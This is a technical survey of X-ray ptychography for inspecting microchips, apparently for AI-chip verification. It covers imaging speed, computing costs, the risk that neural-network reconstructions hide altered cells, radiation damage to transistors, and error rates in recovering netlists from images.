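At older types of synchrotron, only about one percent of the X-rays are coherent, as Lyubomirskiy, Wittwer and colleagues (2022) note in *Multi-beam X-ray ptychography using coded probes for rapid non-destructive high resolution imaging*. Ptychography beamlines normally discard the rest. Multi-beam ptychography uses some of it by sending several small beams through different parts of the chip at once. Each beam is coherent, but the beams don't interfere with one another, so the detector records the sum of their patterns.

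The software then has to work out which part of the sum came from which beam. Lyubomirskiy's team gave each beam a distinct shape and phase pattern, which leave a recognisable trace in the data. According to analytica-world's *High-speed imaging of microchips*, the team used three beams to take one flat view of an 80 by 80 µm area of a chip in an hour and a quarter, about a third of the usual time, at a resolution of 95 nm. At the same speed, a single view of a square centimetre would take more than two years.

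The number of beams has grown since the first experiments. *Multi-beam X-ray ptychography for high-throughput coherent diffraction imaging* demonstrated two beams in 2020 and found the images about as good as those from a single beam. In 2024, *X‐Ray Multibeam Ptychography at up to 20 keV* reported up to 12 beams, which passed through an array of tiny lenses printed with a laser. The samples included a microchip. The experiment's higher photon energies, 13 and 20 keV, also suit a thick die.

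Twelve beams could cut the 545 years to about 45. But this gain can't simply be multiplied by the gain from a better source, because extra beams use light that isn't coherent with the first one, and upgraded synchrotrons produce less of that light. If the coherent share rises from 1 to 40 percent, the total light is enough for only two or three beams of that strength. Extra beams are therefore most useful at synchrotrons that haven't been upgraded. They may also reduce the demands on the detector, since each recorded pattern covers several parts of the chip. But each pixel must then provide information about several parts at once, so the patterns must overlap more or have more pixels as beams are added.

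### Data and computing

The patterns take up far more space than the finished image. If each of the 110 billion patterns has 512 by 512 pixels, at two bytes per pixel, the raw data come to 58 petabytes. A 20-day scan would produce them at 34 gigabytes per second. Compression would shrink the data a great deal, because most pixels far from the centre record no photons. The finished volume, with 10 nm voxels of one byte each, would take up half a petabyte.

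Saving the data can already be the slowest step. Batey and colleagues needed three hours for a tomography scan of a battery particle that would have taken 15 minutes if their system could have saved data continuously. Other beamlines can save several gigabytes per second, so this problem has a known engineering solution, at least at present speeds.

The calculations take longer than the measurement. Kang and colleagues' scan took 12.5 hours, but reconstructing its 349 views took 362 hours on eight graphics processors. Reconstructing a square centimetre would take almost 1,800 years on the same eight processors, or one year on about 14,000 of them. The processors were a 2017 model, and newer ones are several times faster.

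A better program can save as much time as better hardware. The program that Gruen and colleagues used for their microcontroller would need about 225 years on one processor for a square centimetre, or less than three months on a thousand. Their scan had only 240 views, and one with more would take longer to process. Different processors can work on different parts of a chip, so computing time depends mainly on how much money is available for processors. But a die can be in only one X-ray beam at a time, so a second instrument would not speed up its scan.

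### Measuring less

A scan with fewer views uses fewer photons, records fewer diffraction patterns and needs less computing. Aidukas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that high-resolution X-ray methods still lack the throughput for large-scale inspection of chips. They plan scans that would take advantage of a chip's flat layers, but have published no figures for them. Within a layer, the material changes abruptly from side to side but stays much the same from top to bottom. If the scan needed a resolution of 20 nm sideways but only 60 nm in depth, the volume would contain a third as many elements as it would at 20 nm in every direction. The group also plans to adjust the settings of each view to suit its angle.

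This kind of prior knowledge carries little risk in a search for hardware trojans, because a foundry has to print an altered layer the same way as an unaltered one.

Neural networks can save much more time. Kang and colleagues used one to produce a finished volume from 29 views instead of 349. A short calculation first makes a rough volume of only five slices, which are too thick to separate the chip's layers. The network then turns these into 280 thin slices. They trained it on one part of the chip, where they had both the rough volume and a full reconstruction, and tested it on another. For a strip of 4.5 by 93 µm, the time for measurement and computing fell from 68 hours to 38 minutes. Most of this 108-fold saving came from the computing. The measurement became 12 times shorter, which would reduce the 61 years for a square centimetre to about five.

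*Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* describes a network called ADePt, which starts from random noise and changes its output until the volume would produce the measured views. It doesn't learn from other circuits. The network's structure favours orderly shapes over noise, and the program also favours uniform blocks with sharp borders. With 125 views instead of 2,000, the measurement time for 26 by 38 µm of a 16 nm chip fell from 11.1 hours to about 42 minutes. A square centimetre would take about eight years instead of 127. Some fine features looked clearer than in the full reconstruction, but the researchers note that this came "at the cost of quantitativeness", meaning that brightness no longer reliably indicates the material's density.

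### When the network has only seen normal circuits

A network trained on normal circuits may reconstruct a normal circuit where someone has altered the chip. This risk grows with the amount of information the network must supply. The 29 views in Kang and colleagues' method span 34 degrees, so they measure about 19% of the directions in Fourier space. The network fills in the other 81% based on the circuits in its training data. This works well for an ordinary chip because the missing parts of one standard cell look like those of the next.

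Suppose an attacker has replaced a NAND cell with a NOR cell. The two have similar outlines and differ in a few short wires and vias. If the difference shows up clearly in the measured directions, the network should reconstruct the right cell. If it lies mostly in the unmeasured directions, both cells fit the data about equally well, and the network will tend to produce whichever was more common in its training data. The image would still be sharp, and nothing in it would show that the measurements had not settled which cell was there.

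Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their network would need retraining for significantly different structures, such as wires at 45 degrees. Those structures might at least produce a visibly poor image, but a competent trojan might not, because it consists of ordinary cells and wires.

The published tests are a weak check for this danger because they measure how well a reconstruction matches on average. A rerouted wire 32 nm wide, 60 nm tall and 500 nm long fills about 350 voxels at the voxel size Kang and colleagues used. Their test volume had 600 million voxels, so if the network left out the whole wire, the error rate would rise by less than one in a million. They report no test on an altered circuit. They also had no design file for the chip, so they used their own full reconstruction as the correct answer, excluding the layers that were ambiguous even there. Another network, trained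 on images of similar circuits, had already sharpened the views used for that reconstruction.

Properly testing whether a trained network's images can omit a trojan requires a real change in the chip or in the diffraction patterns. Puschner and colleagues' red team altered only the design files, which was a fair test of electron microscope images but would reveal very little about a trained network. The network would reconstruct the unaltered chip correctly, and comparing the result with the altered file would reveal the difference. Testers could instead simulate the patterns that an altered chip would produce and feed those to the network.

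ADePt is safer in this respect because it has no learned cells to draw from and compares its volume with the measured views throughout the calculation. Its bias toward simple shapes could still erase a thin wire or close a narrow gap when there are few views. An inspector could similarly check a trained network's output by calculating the diffraction patterns that the volume should produce and comparing them with the recorded ones. This would expose many wrong guesses in the directions that the scan measured. The unmeasured directions have no recorded patterns to compare, so the only remedy there is to measure more views.

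An inspector could therefore use a network for a quick first scan and then rescan some places in full, including some chosen at random, because a place where the network has hidden a change would not look suspicious. The full scans would be no faster per square micrometre, so at the pace of the 2019 fine scan, rescanning even 1% of a square centimetre would take five and a half years.

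## Does the chip still work after it has been imaged?

No published experiment appears to show that a chip still works after X-ray ptychography. Several experiments could not test this because the team had first cut a small piece out of the chip. Even in an intact chip, a scan fine enough to trace the smallest wires probably gives the transistors an X-ray dose hundreds of times larger than one that measurably changed a transistor at the 22 nm node.

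Researchers use "non-destructive" to mean three things. It can mean only that the scan doesn't consume the material, so it can be scanned again. *Chip Scan*, by Holler and colleagues, uses the word this way. It can also mean that the die stays in one piece. Or it can mean that the chip still meets its specification when it goes back into its machine, which is what the owner of a verification chip needs. When the first sharp images came out in 2017, Physics World noted that the imaging was non-destructive but the sample preparation was not.

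### What the teams did to their chips

| Scan | Preparation | Is the die whole? | Could the chip work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, detector chip and Intel processor | Ion beam cut out a pillar about 10 µm across | No | No |
| 2019, logic chip at the 16 nm node | Polishing left 20 µm of silicon on a bare die | Yes, but thinner | Perhaps |
| 2024, processor at the 7 nm node | Ion beam cut out a piece less than 5 µm across | No | No |
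| 2023 and 2026, NIST, chip at the 130 nm node | Removal of the upper metal layers, thinning of the silicon, platinum coating | No, most of the wiring above the lowest layers is gone | No |
| 2026, microcontroller at the 40 nm node | Exposure of the die and thinning from the back | Yes, but thinner | Perhaps |

The Paul Scherrer Institute said in 2017 that its sample remained undamaged throughout the measurement. This is true of the sample, a small pillar, but the processor it came from was already ruined. The record image of 2024 has the same limitation, because the institute cut that sample from a commercial chip, which eeNews Europe's *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record* identifies as an AMD processor.

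Of the chips that stayed flat, the NIST chip was altered the most. It was only about 12 µm thick after thinning, so Fonseca and colleagues had to mount it on glassy carbon for support. Levine's *X-Ray Tomography of Integrated Circuit Interconnects* describes an early example of thinning, in which a team reduced a sample of aluminium and tungsten wiring to several micrometres for a scan at the Advanced Photon Source.

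Only two of the chips might still have worked after imaging: the logic chip that Holler and colleagues polished in 2019 and the microcontroller that Gruen and colleagues described in 2026. The 2026 paper reports no electrical test of the microcontroller before or after the scan.

### Putting a thinned chip back into service

The teams thin the silicon because practically no X-rays of 6.2 keV would get through a die of normal thickness. A die is often about 700 µm thick, and at the slant that laminography requires, the path through it is about 1.4 mm. According to standard tables of X-ray constants, about one photon in 400 would get through at 12.4 keV, the energy Gruen and colleagues used, and about a fifth at 20 keV.

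Harder X-rays could make thinning unnecessary, but they give a weaker signal. The phase shift in copper is about a third as large at 20 keV as at 6.2 keV, so the scan needs about ten times as many photons for the same picture, and synchrotrons supply fewer coherent photons at high energies. Physics World reported in 2017 that imaging a complete off-the-shelf chip would need a more powerful source than the researchers had. *Chip Scan* mentions one X-ray measurement of unthinned chips that detects strain in the material but does not trace the wiring.

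A chip can still work after it has been thinned. The transistors use only the top few micrometres of the silicon, and manufacturers of stacked memory routinely thin their dies to a few tens of micrometres. But a die with 20 µm of silicon bends and cracks easily. It also spreads heat poorly, which matters more for a processor that consumes hundreds of watts than for a small verification chip.

Removing the package is probably the riskier step. A technician has to dissolve or grind away the material around the die without harming its contacts, and later attach the die to a new package and test it again. Each of these steps can break a working chip. If the verification chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure, as some proposals suggest, opening the enclosure is meant to disable the chip.

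Scanning the bare die before packaging would be simpler. The factory would thin the die to a thickness that suits both the X-rays and the package, and the inspectors would return it for assembly after the scan. This removes the mechanical problem for new chips, but someone would have to verify that the die in the finished package is the one that was scanned. It doesn't help with chips already in use.

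Stacked dies are harder to image without breaking them, because they share a large number of tiny connections and nobody can take the stack apart and put it back together. Many AI processors have stacks of memory dies next to them in the same package, and some designs also stack logic. *Assessing Compatibility of Advanced IC Packages to X-ray Based Physical Inspection* (Khan, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes X-ray imaging as a crucial method for checking finished chips and advanced packages, but ptychography would have to work at a far finer scale.

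The number of views needed rises with the thickness of the patterned region. If two dies are stacked face to back and their wiring spans 60 µm from top to bottom, a scan at 18.9 nm resolution needs about 18,000 views by the laminography formula given earlier, compared with about 2,300 for the single chip in the 2019 study. The wiring would also extend far beyond the depth of field, and the X-rays would pass through every die in the stack, including any the inspector is not interested in.

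### How X-rays change a transistor

X-rays do their electrical damage mainly in the insulators. When an insulator such as silicon dioxide absorbs an X-ray, electrons break loose and leave behind holes that behave like positive charges. The electrons move easily and soon leave the insulator, but the holes drift slowly toward its edge, where some get stuck (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Deep Neural Network-Driven Reliability Assessment Methodology for Total Ionizing Dose Effects*).

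The trapped positive charge acts like a small extra voltage on the transistor's gate. In the common type of transistor that a positive gate voltage turns on, this lowers the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor starts to conduct, so the transistor leaks more current when it is supposed to be off. Some holes also react at the border between the insulator and the silicon, creating defects that trap charge and slow the current.

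Deng and colleagues measured the effect on one transistor at the 22 nm node. They kept it powered, gave it X-rays in steps up to 250 krad (2.5 kGy), and tested it after each step:

| Property | Before | After 250 krad |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold voltage | 0.288 V | 0.233 V |
| Current when on | 814 µA per µm of width | 883 µA per µm |
| Current when off | 120 nA per µm | 582 nA per µm |

The transistor still switched. A chip full of such transistors might still compute correctly but be outside its specification, because the transistors that are off would leak nearly five times as much current. Circuits that depend on exact voltages or timing could fail.

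This transistor is probably more sensitive than those in most AI processors because it sits on a buried layer of oxide, which gives the holes a large volume to collect in. Most processors don't have this layer, but they do have oxide between their fins, where charge can also build up.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Degradation Induced by Total Ionizing Dose and Hot Carrier Injection*, simulated a 14 nm fin transistor, also with a buried oxide. At 1 Mrad (10 kGy), the leakage rose to 13 times its original value in the worst case, with voltage on both ends of the channel and none on the gate. With no voltage anywhere, the leakage only doubled and the threshold shifted by less than 5%. Simulation is weaker evidence than measurement, but Deng and colleagues' own simulations also show a smaller shift without power than in the worst case. An inspector should leave the chip switched off during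 the scan, because the electric field in a powered transistor pushes the holes to where they do the most harm.

Flash memory is also vulnerable because it stores each bit as a small amount of charge surrounded by insulator, and X-rays can free or neutralise some of that charge. The bit may then change even if the transistor is otherwise undamaged. The owner could reload the contents afterwards if the circuits for erasing and writing still work, but those circuits run at higher voltages and have thicker oxides, which trap more charge. The microcontroller that Gruen and colleagues scanned keeps its program in flash memory on the same die, so it would be a good chip for testing these effects.

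If X-rays make the transistors in a computer's main memory leakier, the capacitors that store its bits lose their charge sooner. Some security chips derive a secret key from small random differences between their transistors. If X-rays shift the transistors' threshold voltages, the key may change, and a chip used for verification could become unable to prove its identity without showing any visible fault.

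### Calculating the dose

The absorbed dose follows from three numbers:

dose = N × E × (μ/ρ)

N is the number of photons per unit area, E is the energy of one photon, and μ/ρ is the mass absorption coefficient, which describes how strongly a material absorbs X-rays of that energy for its weight. *X-ray analog pixel array detector for single synchrotron bunch time-resolved imaging* (2010) gives an example that can serve as a check. A beam of 300 billion photons per second per square millimetre, at 8 keV, falls on silicon for 94 hours:

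- N = 1.0 × 10¹⁹ photons per cm²
- E = 8 keV = 1.28 × 10⁻¹⁵ J
- μ/ρ = 64 cm²/g
- dose ≈ 830,000 J/g, or 830 MGy

The paper gives about 800 MGy, so the formula works.

For a ptychographic scan, the contrast sets a lower limit on the number of photons. A copper cube 19 nm on a side shifts the phase of a 6.2 keV wave by about one degree more than the same volume of glass would. To distinguish the cube from noise reliably, the scan should measure this phase to within about a fifth of a degree, which takes some 30,000 photons through the face of the cube. All the views can share these photons, because the software combines them. The cube's face has an area of 361 nm², so N is about 8.3 × 10¹⁵ photons per cm². With a μ/ρ of 134 cm²/g for silicon, the dose is

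8.3 × 10¹⁵ × 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ J × 134 cm²/g ≈ 1,100 J/g = 1.1 MGy

or 110 Mrad. That is 440 times the dose that Deng and colleagues gave their transistor. The oxide, where the charge gets trapped, absorbs somewhat more than half as much per gram as the silicon does, which doesn't change the picture.

The dose follows the same fourth-power law as the number of photons:

| Resolution | Least dose to silicon |
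|---|---|
| 500 nm | 2 Gy (0.2 krad) |
| 100 nm | 1.4 kGy (140 krad) |
| 50 nm | 23 kGy (2.3 Mrad) |
| 19 nm | 1.1 MGy (110 Mrad) |
| 4 nm | 560 MGy (56,000 Mrad) |

Real scans deliver more than this minimum dose. If 100 million photons per second reached the chip throughout the 53-hour fine scan in 2019, in which each view covered 50 by 26 µm, the dose would have been about 200 MGy, nearly 200 times the minimum. This flux is an assumption, and the dose is proportional to it. At the same flux, the overview scan at 500 nm would have delivered between 1 and 2 MGy, although a few gray would have been enough for the contrast. A filter, or a shutter that closes while the stage moves, could prevent most of this excess dose.

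Harder X-rays don't reduce the dose. Doubling the energy from 6.2 to 12.4 keV halves the phase shift, which quadruples the number of photons needed, and each photon carries twice the energy. Silicon absorbs only about a seventh as large a fraction of those photons, so the dose is almost the same. Taking fewer views reduces the dose if the exposure per view stays the same. Going from 2,000 views to 125, as in *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits*, would cut the dose to a sixteenth, but it carries the risks of filling in missing data described earlier.

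The NIST instrument is no gentler on the chip, even though its source is much weaker. Its detector counted 40 billion photons in the 2026 scan and covers about 1/36 of the sphere around the source, so the platinum must have emitted at least 1.4 trillion. The circuit is only 10 µm from the platinum, so roughly 700 million photons crossed each square micrometre in the middle of the scanned area. That is a dose of nearly 10 MGy, for an image several times coarser than the Swiss one.

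Only the scanned area and its immediate surroundings receive these doses, but the beam passes through the full thickness of the chip, so every layer there is exposed, including the transistors. At a density of 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a circle 40 µm across contains about 125,000 of them, and a single failure in the wrong place can disable the chip.

### What chips have survived

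Physicists who build X-ray and particle detectors have tested how much radiation their chips can take. Together with the results above, their tests give a rough scale:

| Chip or transistor | Dose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 nm transistor, powered | 2.5 kGy | Leakage nearly five times as high |
| Readout circuits of an image sensor, 65 nm | 10 kGy | Hardly any change |
| 14 nm fin transistor, simulated | 10 kGy | Leakage 2 to 13 times as high |
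| Pixel detector chip, hardened half | 600 kGy | Works, with more leakage |
| Medipix3 detector chip | 4.6 MGy | Still operational |
| AGIPD detector chip | 100 MGy | Not functional |

The image sensor is the most useful comparison for an ordinary commercial chip. Chao, Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *Random Telegraph Noises from the Source Follower, the Photodiode Dark Current*, kept it unpowered during the exposure, as an inspector would. Up to 1 Mrad, its readout circuits barely changed, but its light-sensitive pixels leaked more current and became noisier. This is encouraging for a scan at 100 nm, but a scan at 19 nm needs at least a hundred times that dose.

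Some chips survive at that level. *Medipix3 proton and carbon ion measurements across full energy ranges* (2021) cites a test in which a Medipix3 chip was still operational after 460 Mrad of X-rays, four times the minimum for a 19 nm scan. But Medipix3 is a radiation-detecting chip, and a chip can be "operational" without meeting every specification. The chip in the 600 kGy result above also had extra protection in its design and was held at −24 °C.

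*Challenges for the Adaptive Gain Integrating Pixel Detector (AGIPD) design* (2013) describes a chip for the European X-ray laser. Its noise rose by 30 to 40% and levelled off above about 1 MGy, but at 100 MGy the chip stopped working. If the 2019 scan did deliver about 200 MGy, the transistors in the scanned circle received twice the dose at which a chip meant for use in an X-ray beam failed, so they may well have stopped working too. At the theoretical minimum of 1.1 MGy, the outcome is much less certain, and a verification chip designed to tolerate radiation might still work.

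### Repairing the damage with heat

Annealing, or heating a chip after exposure, can release some of the trapped charge. The AGIPD chip that failed at 100 MGy worked again after annealing, though its analogue circuits performed less well than before. The chip had received its dose in about a week at room temperature.

Heat during the exposure has the opposite effect. *Dose rate dependence of TID damage to 65 nm CMOS transistors* (2024) notes that damage is more severe at high temperatures, and the chip it tested, made for a particle detector at CERN, sat on a plate cooled to −10 °C. A likely reason is that heat speeds up the reactions that create defects at the edge of the silicon, which are harder to remove than trapped holes. An inspector would therefore scan the chip cold and unpowered, and heat it afterwards.

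The annealing temperature a chip can withstand depends on what is attached to it. Solder melts at a little over 200 °C, while a bare die withstands about 400 °C, which is another reason to scan before packaging. Annealing would also erase some of the data remaining in flash memory. A chip that passes its tests after annealing may still age faster than one never exposed to X-rays.

### Does the chip change shape?

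High doses can also deform a sample. This affects the image more than the electronics, because a chip that shrinks by 20 nm during the scan no longer matches the views recorded earlier. Deformation is often the main limit when imaging biological samples. *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure* (2025), a ptychography study, cooled its samples below 95 K (−178 °C) to reduce it.

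Aidukas and colleagues say the silicon and metals in their sample have good radiation stability, which is consistent with the 4 nm image they obtained at what must have been an enormous dose. This evidence concerns only the chip's structure, and a transistor can stop switching even if it keeps its shape to the nanometre.

Holler and colleagues still list radiation damage as one possible limit on resolution. They found flat samples considerably more stable than isolated pillars, and say the reconstruction can correct for small deformations at higher doses. The insulators between the wires are probably the main concern, because in modern chips they are often porous and contain carbon. If they shrink, they could strain the metal around them, so a chip that looks unharmed in the image might crack later.

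### The missing test

The closest work to a before-and-after test is *Analyzing the Impact of X-ray Tomography on the Reliability of Integrated Circuits* (Dogan, Alam and colleagues, 2015), which examined the effect of coarser, micrometre-resolution tomography. Inspectors use this method to find counterfeit chips without opening the package. By the fourth-power law, a scan at 1 µm needs several million times fewer photons than one at 19 nm, so a chip might tolerate the coarser scan but not the finer one.

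A proper test would be fairly easy and wouldn't need a synchrotron, because the transistors respond to the dose, not the coherence of the beam. It could use the same method as the test of the CERN chip, which contains ring oscillators, closed loops of logic gates whose speed depends on the condition of their transistors. The experimenters measured them at least once every 0.1 Mrad. Their X-ray tube delivered up to 30 Mrad per hour. At that rate, a commercial chip would reach the minimum dose for a 19 nm scan in less than four hours and 200 MGy in four weeks.

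To test whether imaging damages a chip, experimenters would need a batch of identical chips, some of which stay out of the beam. They would measure leakage, speed, memory retention and flash contents before the exposure, straight after it and again some months later. They would also need to thin and repackage a separate group without exposing it to X-rays, to tell whether a failure came from those steps or from the X-rays.

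### Imaging a chip while it runs

In 2017 Gabriel Aeppli of the Paul Scherrer Institute hoped that researchers would be able to image the same area of a whole chip several times and see how external influences change it. Doing this with the power on would be even harder. *In situ ptychographic x-ray nanotomography of temperature-controlled crystallization processes* reports that nanotomography of samples under changing conditions remains rare, because the sample has to stay still to within nanometres for a long time and the high dose may damage it.

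Both problems get worse in a running chip. It heats up, and silicon expands by 2.6 nm per millimetre for each degree. If part of the die warms by 10 degrees, a point a millimetre away moves by 26 nm, more than the resolution of the 2019 scan. The operating voltages also drive the trapped charge to where it does the most harm. At the flux assumed above, and with a beam 5 µm wide, a single exposure would deliver about 9 kGy, more than three times the dose in Deng and colleagues' test, and a full scan takes more than a million exposures. Each absorbed photon also frees about 1,700 electrons in the silicon, and in large numbers these electrons can disturb the chip's computation.

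A successful scan of a running chip could show slow physical change, such as a gap opening in a copper line after months of heavy current, but it would not show what the chip was computing. Signals are far too fast for exposures of a tenth of a second, and the charge they move hardly alters the electron density of a wire. Failure analysts would value images of the slow changes, but they can get most of that information by scanning the chip with the power off, running it elsewhere and scanning it again, if it survives the first scan.

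## Can the circuit be recovered from the images?

Software has correctly extracted the wires in part of one metal layer from an X-ray volume of a 16 nm chip. Nobody seems to have published a complete netlist recovered from X-ray images. Researchers have recovered netlists with electron microscopes for two decades, mostly from older chips, and their experience shows how good an X-ray volume would have to be for the same task.

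If the inspector has a trusted layout file, the software only needs to check that the chip matches it. Without such a file, or if the designer is also under suspicion, an analyst has the harder job of recovering the whole circuit and then working out what it does.

### From the volume to the netlist

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, divide the electron-microscope route into five stages: preparing the sample, imaging it, joining the images into a stack of layers, marking the wires and transistors, and extracting the netlist. An X-ray scan produces a volume directly, so nobody has to remove layers or line them up afterwards. The remaining work goes roughly like this:

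1. **Flatten the volume.** A chip never lies exactly level in the reconstruction. Across a region 40 µm wide, a tilt of a tenth of a degree raises one edge by 70 nm, and the lowest metal layers are only a few tens of nanometres thick. Software fits a smooth surface to a layer it can recognise, then shifts the volume until that surface is level.
2. **Cut it into layers.** The software takes a horizontal slice through each layer of wires and each layer of vias. The average density at each depth helps to find them, because wires fill much more of their layer than vias do.
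3. **Separate metal from insulator.** This step is called segmentation. The simplest method is a threshold: every voxel above a certain density counts as metal. To choose the threshold, a program can fit two bell curves to the densities in the volume, one for metal and one for insulator.
4. **Trace the wires and vias.** The program gives each connected piece of metal a number, then merges the numbers of pieces that a via joins. All the metal with the same number forms one net, meaning that it carries the same signal.
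5. **Recognise the standard cells.** The program compares small areas with a library of cell images. Alternatively, it identifies individual transistors and looks for known circuits in the way they are connected.
6. **Assemble the netlist.** The program lists every cell and the net attached to each of its terminals.

A single brightness threshold rarely segments a whole layer correctly, even though copper is much denser than the glass around it. In the microcontroller that Gruen and colleagues scanned, for example, the brightness of the background around the contacts varies from place to place. A threshold that is too low merges neighbouring wires, so the program records a short circuit that doesn't exist, and one that is too high breaks thin wires up into open circuits.

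The reconstruction method also affects the threshold. *Coupled Stochastic Multigrid Reconstruction for Blind Ptychography* (2025) compares four algorithms on the same 812 diffraction patterns of a 65 nm chip. All four recovered the main structures, but the contrast and background texture of the phase images differed, so a threshold tuned for one might fail on another. The comparison was visual and did not measure how accurately the images show the circuit.

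### Reading a two-input gate

An inverter, the simplest standard cell, turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Seen from above, it has a power rail along one edge and a ground rail along the other. A p-type transistor, which conducts when its gate voltage is low, lies beside the power rail, and an n-type transistor, which conducts when its gate voltage is high, lies beside the ground rail. One gate line crosses both transistors.

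Suppose the program finds that one net touches the gate line and another touches the right side of both transistors. The power rail touches the left side of the p-type transistor, and the ground rail touches the left side of the n-type one. A low voltage on the first net then connects the second net to power, and a high voltage connects it to ground. The cell is therefore an inverter, with the first net as its input and the second as its output.

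A two-input gate has two gate lines, A and B. They divide each row of transistors into three pieces of silicon, and the contacts on these pieces determine what the cell does. A typical layout looks like this:

| Cell and row | Left of A | Between A and B | Right of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAND, p-type | Power | Output | Power |
| NAND, n-type | Ground | No contact | Output |
| NOR, p-type | Power | No contact | Output |
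| NOR, n-type | Ground | Output | Ground |

In the NAND gate, current must pass through both n-type transistors to flow from the output to ground, so the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. In the NOR gate, current can reach ground through either n-type transistor, so the output is 0 when at least one input is 1.

An upside-down NAND has its contacts in the same places as the NOR, with power and ground exchanged. Chips usually have every second row of cells upside down so that neighbouring rows can share a rail, so an analyst can't identify the gate from its contacts alone. The analyst also has to trace the rails up to the contact pads or find out which transistors are p-type. P-type and n-type transistors differ partly in traces of added elements, which hardly affect the density. Holler and colleagues suggest detecting these elements in the same microscope by X-ray fluorescence, the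 X-rays of characteristic energy that each element gives off.

A program can catch some of its own mistakes at this stage. Suppose it misses the contact to the right of B in the NAND's p-type row. When A is 1 and B is 0, the output is then connected to neither power nor ground, which doesn't happen in an ordinary logic cell. But if the program attaches input B to the wrong neighbouring wire, the result may be a valid circuit with a different function. Karadağ and colleagues note that some errors may be easier to correct in the netlist than in the images, and they call for research on which ones.

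### Checking a chip against its layout

Comparing a chip with a trusted layout file avoids much of this work. The file specifies what should be at every point, so the software can report a difference without recognising any cells or working out what the circuit does. One mistake also doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

Still, a real chip never matches its layout exactly. Corners come out rounded, wire widths vary, and the foundry adds filler squares that aren't in the layout file, so it makes sense to compare connections as well as outlines. Commercial design tools can do this, but they are designed for layouts that contain transistors, and a layout made from images of metal layers has none. In *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts*, Harris, Larson and colleagues extended such tools to compare two layouts that contain only metal.

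In 2020, Holler and colleagues, the Swiss and Californian team, published their test with X-ray data from the lowest metal layer, M1, of the 16 nm chip they had scanned earlier. They extracted the layer with a cut whose depth could vary from patch to patch, then applied a threshold chosen by a program. In the part they checked, the connections between the wires matched the layout file.

The team then replaced a small part of M1 in the layout file with a false pattern. A program compared the altered file with the X-ray data and found the inconsistency. According to the paper, the program could efficiently detect wrong patterns with different metal densities and places where metal was missing.

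This was a very small test. The fine scan covered about 0.02% of the chip, and the team checked the connections in only part of one layer within that area. The conditions were also favourable. The resolution was finer than the tightest wires required, and the long wires in the published image are 576 nm apart. The connection test did not include vias. The team itself chose the false pattern, a block of wrong wiring, which is much easier to find than one moved wire. Levi and Aeppli later recalled that the flaw was "immediately obvious".

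The paper gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell how many false alarms the program would raise on a whole chip that matched its layout. Levi and Aeppli nevertheless predict that, as access to the technique expands, "no flaw, failure, or fiendish trick will be able to hide". The 2020 paper more modestly describes its result as an important first step towards certifying that a chip matches its design.

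### Error rates with electron microscopes

Recovering an unknown design is harder because the software's mistakes can't be corrected against a known layout. The electron-microscope research also lags well behind current chips. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on chips at 22 nm or below, and none on the nanosheet transistors used in the newest nodes.

The best recent error rates are for metal wires. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) adapted a general-purpose image model from Meta to electron-microscope images of chips. The images covered 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with structures from about 200 nm down to 20 nm. They counted shorts, opens, missed wires and wires detected where none existed.

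These are the main published figures, alongside rates calculated from the earlier layout comparison by Puschner and colleagues. All of them come from electron-microscope images:

| Source | Task | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gehrmann and colleagues | New images of the 14 chips used in training | 0.62 errors per 100 wires |
| Gehrmann and colleagues | New images of seven chips used in training | 0.72 errors per 100 wires |
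| Gehrmann and colleagues | Seven chips not used in training | 5.53 errors per 100 wires |
| Puschner and colleagues | Layout comparison, false alarms | About 0.015% of standard cells |
| Puschner and colleagues | Layout comparison, misses | 7.5% of planted changes |

The result for unfamiliar chips is the most relevant to an inspector who receives a new design. It is a large improvement on the best earlier method that Gehrmann and colleagues tested, which made more than 22 errors per 100 wires. But it still means 838 errors, mostly opens, in about 15,000 wires. Delayering caused some of these errors, because in certain images it had torn out vias or removed wires and left only their outlines.

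The error rates for familiar chips are probably a little too high. In the test on seven chips, one image accounted for 92 of the 263 errors because the reference drawing was slightly misaligned with it. The people who checked the references by hand sometimes couldn't tell whether two wires touched. Design files would settle such cases, but the team didn't have them.

Even 0.62 errors per 100 wires is a lot for netlist recovery. If errors were independent, a block of 100 wires would have a 54% chance of being error-free, and a block of 1,000 wires would have a 0.2% chance. Real errors cluster in poor images, so more blocks would be error-free than this calculation suggests, but a large circuit would still contain many errors.

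People therefore have to correct the results. Karadağ and colleagues consider fully automatic recognition unrealistic and suggest that programs should report a confidence level for their results, so that a person can check the doubtful places. SAMSEM already does a simple version of this. It segments each image at two scales, and if both results are full of speckles, it marks that patch for manual inspection.

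Speed is less of a problem. SAMSEM takes 0.92 seconds to process a patch of 512 by 512 pixels. At 10 nm per pixel, one graphics processor would need about 41 days per square centimetre of each layer, but the work can be split across many processors.

The published tools need testing before anyone relies on them. Karadağ and colleagues examined all 30 sets of tools, images and other material released with the papers they surveyed, including papers on netlist analysis. They could reproduce the key results for only seven sets, mostly because files or reference data were missing.

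### What happens with a billion vias

Gehrmann and colleagues left out vias, which they say simpler methods can detect reliably, so their work gives no error rate for them. But a large processor has billions of vias, and even a very low error rate produces many errors. Suppose a chip has N vias, of which an attacker has altered k. The program wrongly flags an unaltered via with probability α and overlooks an altered one with probability β. Then:

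expected false alarms = (N − k) × α

expected misses = k × β

If 20 of a billion vias are altered and the error rates α and β are both 0.62%, this gives 6.2 million false alarms and 0.12 misses. Checking the alarms at one minute each would take one person about 50 working years.

The low number of misses is based on the assumption that an altered via is as easy to judge as any other. In practice, α and β can be very different, and in the comparison by Puschner and colleagues, β was about 500 times α. If their rates also applied to vias, the inspector would get about 150,000 false alarms and miss one or two of the 20 alterations. An attacker who knew the method could also choose vias that show up poorly in the images, which would raise β further.

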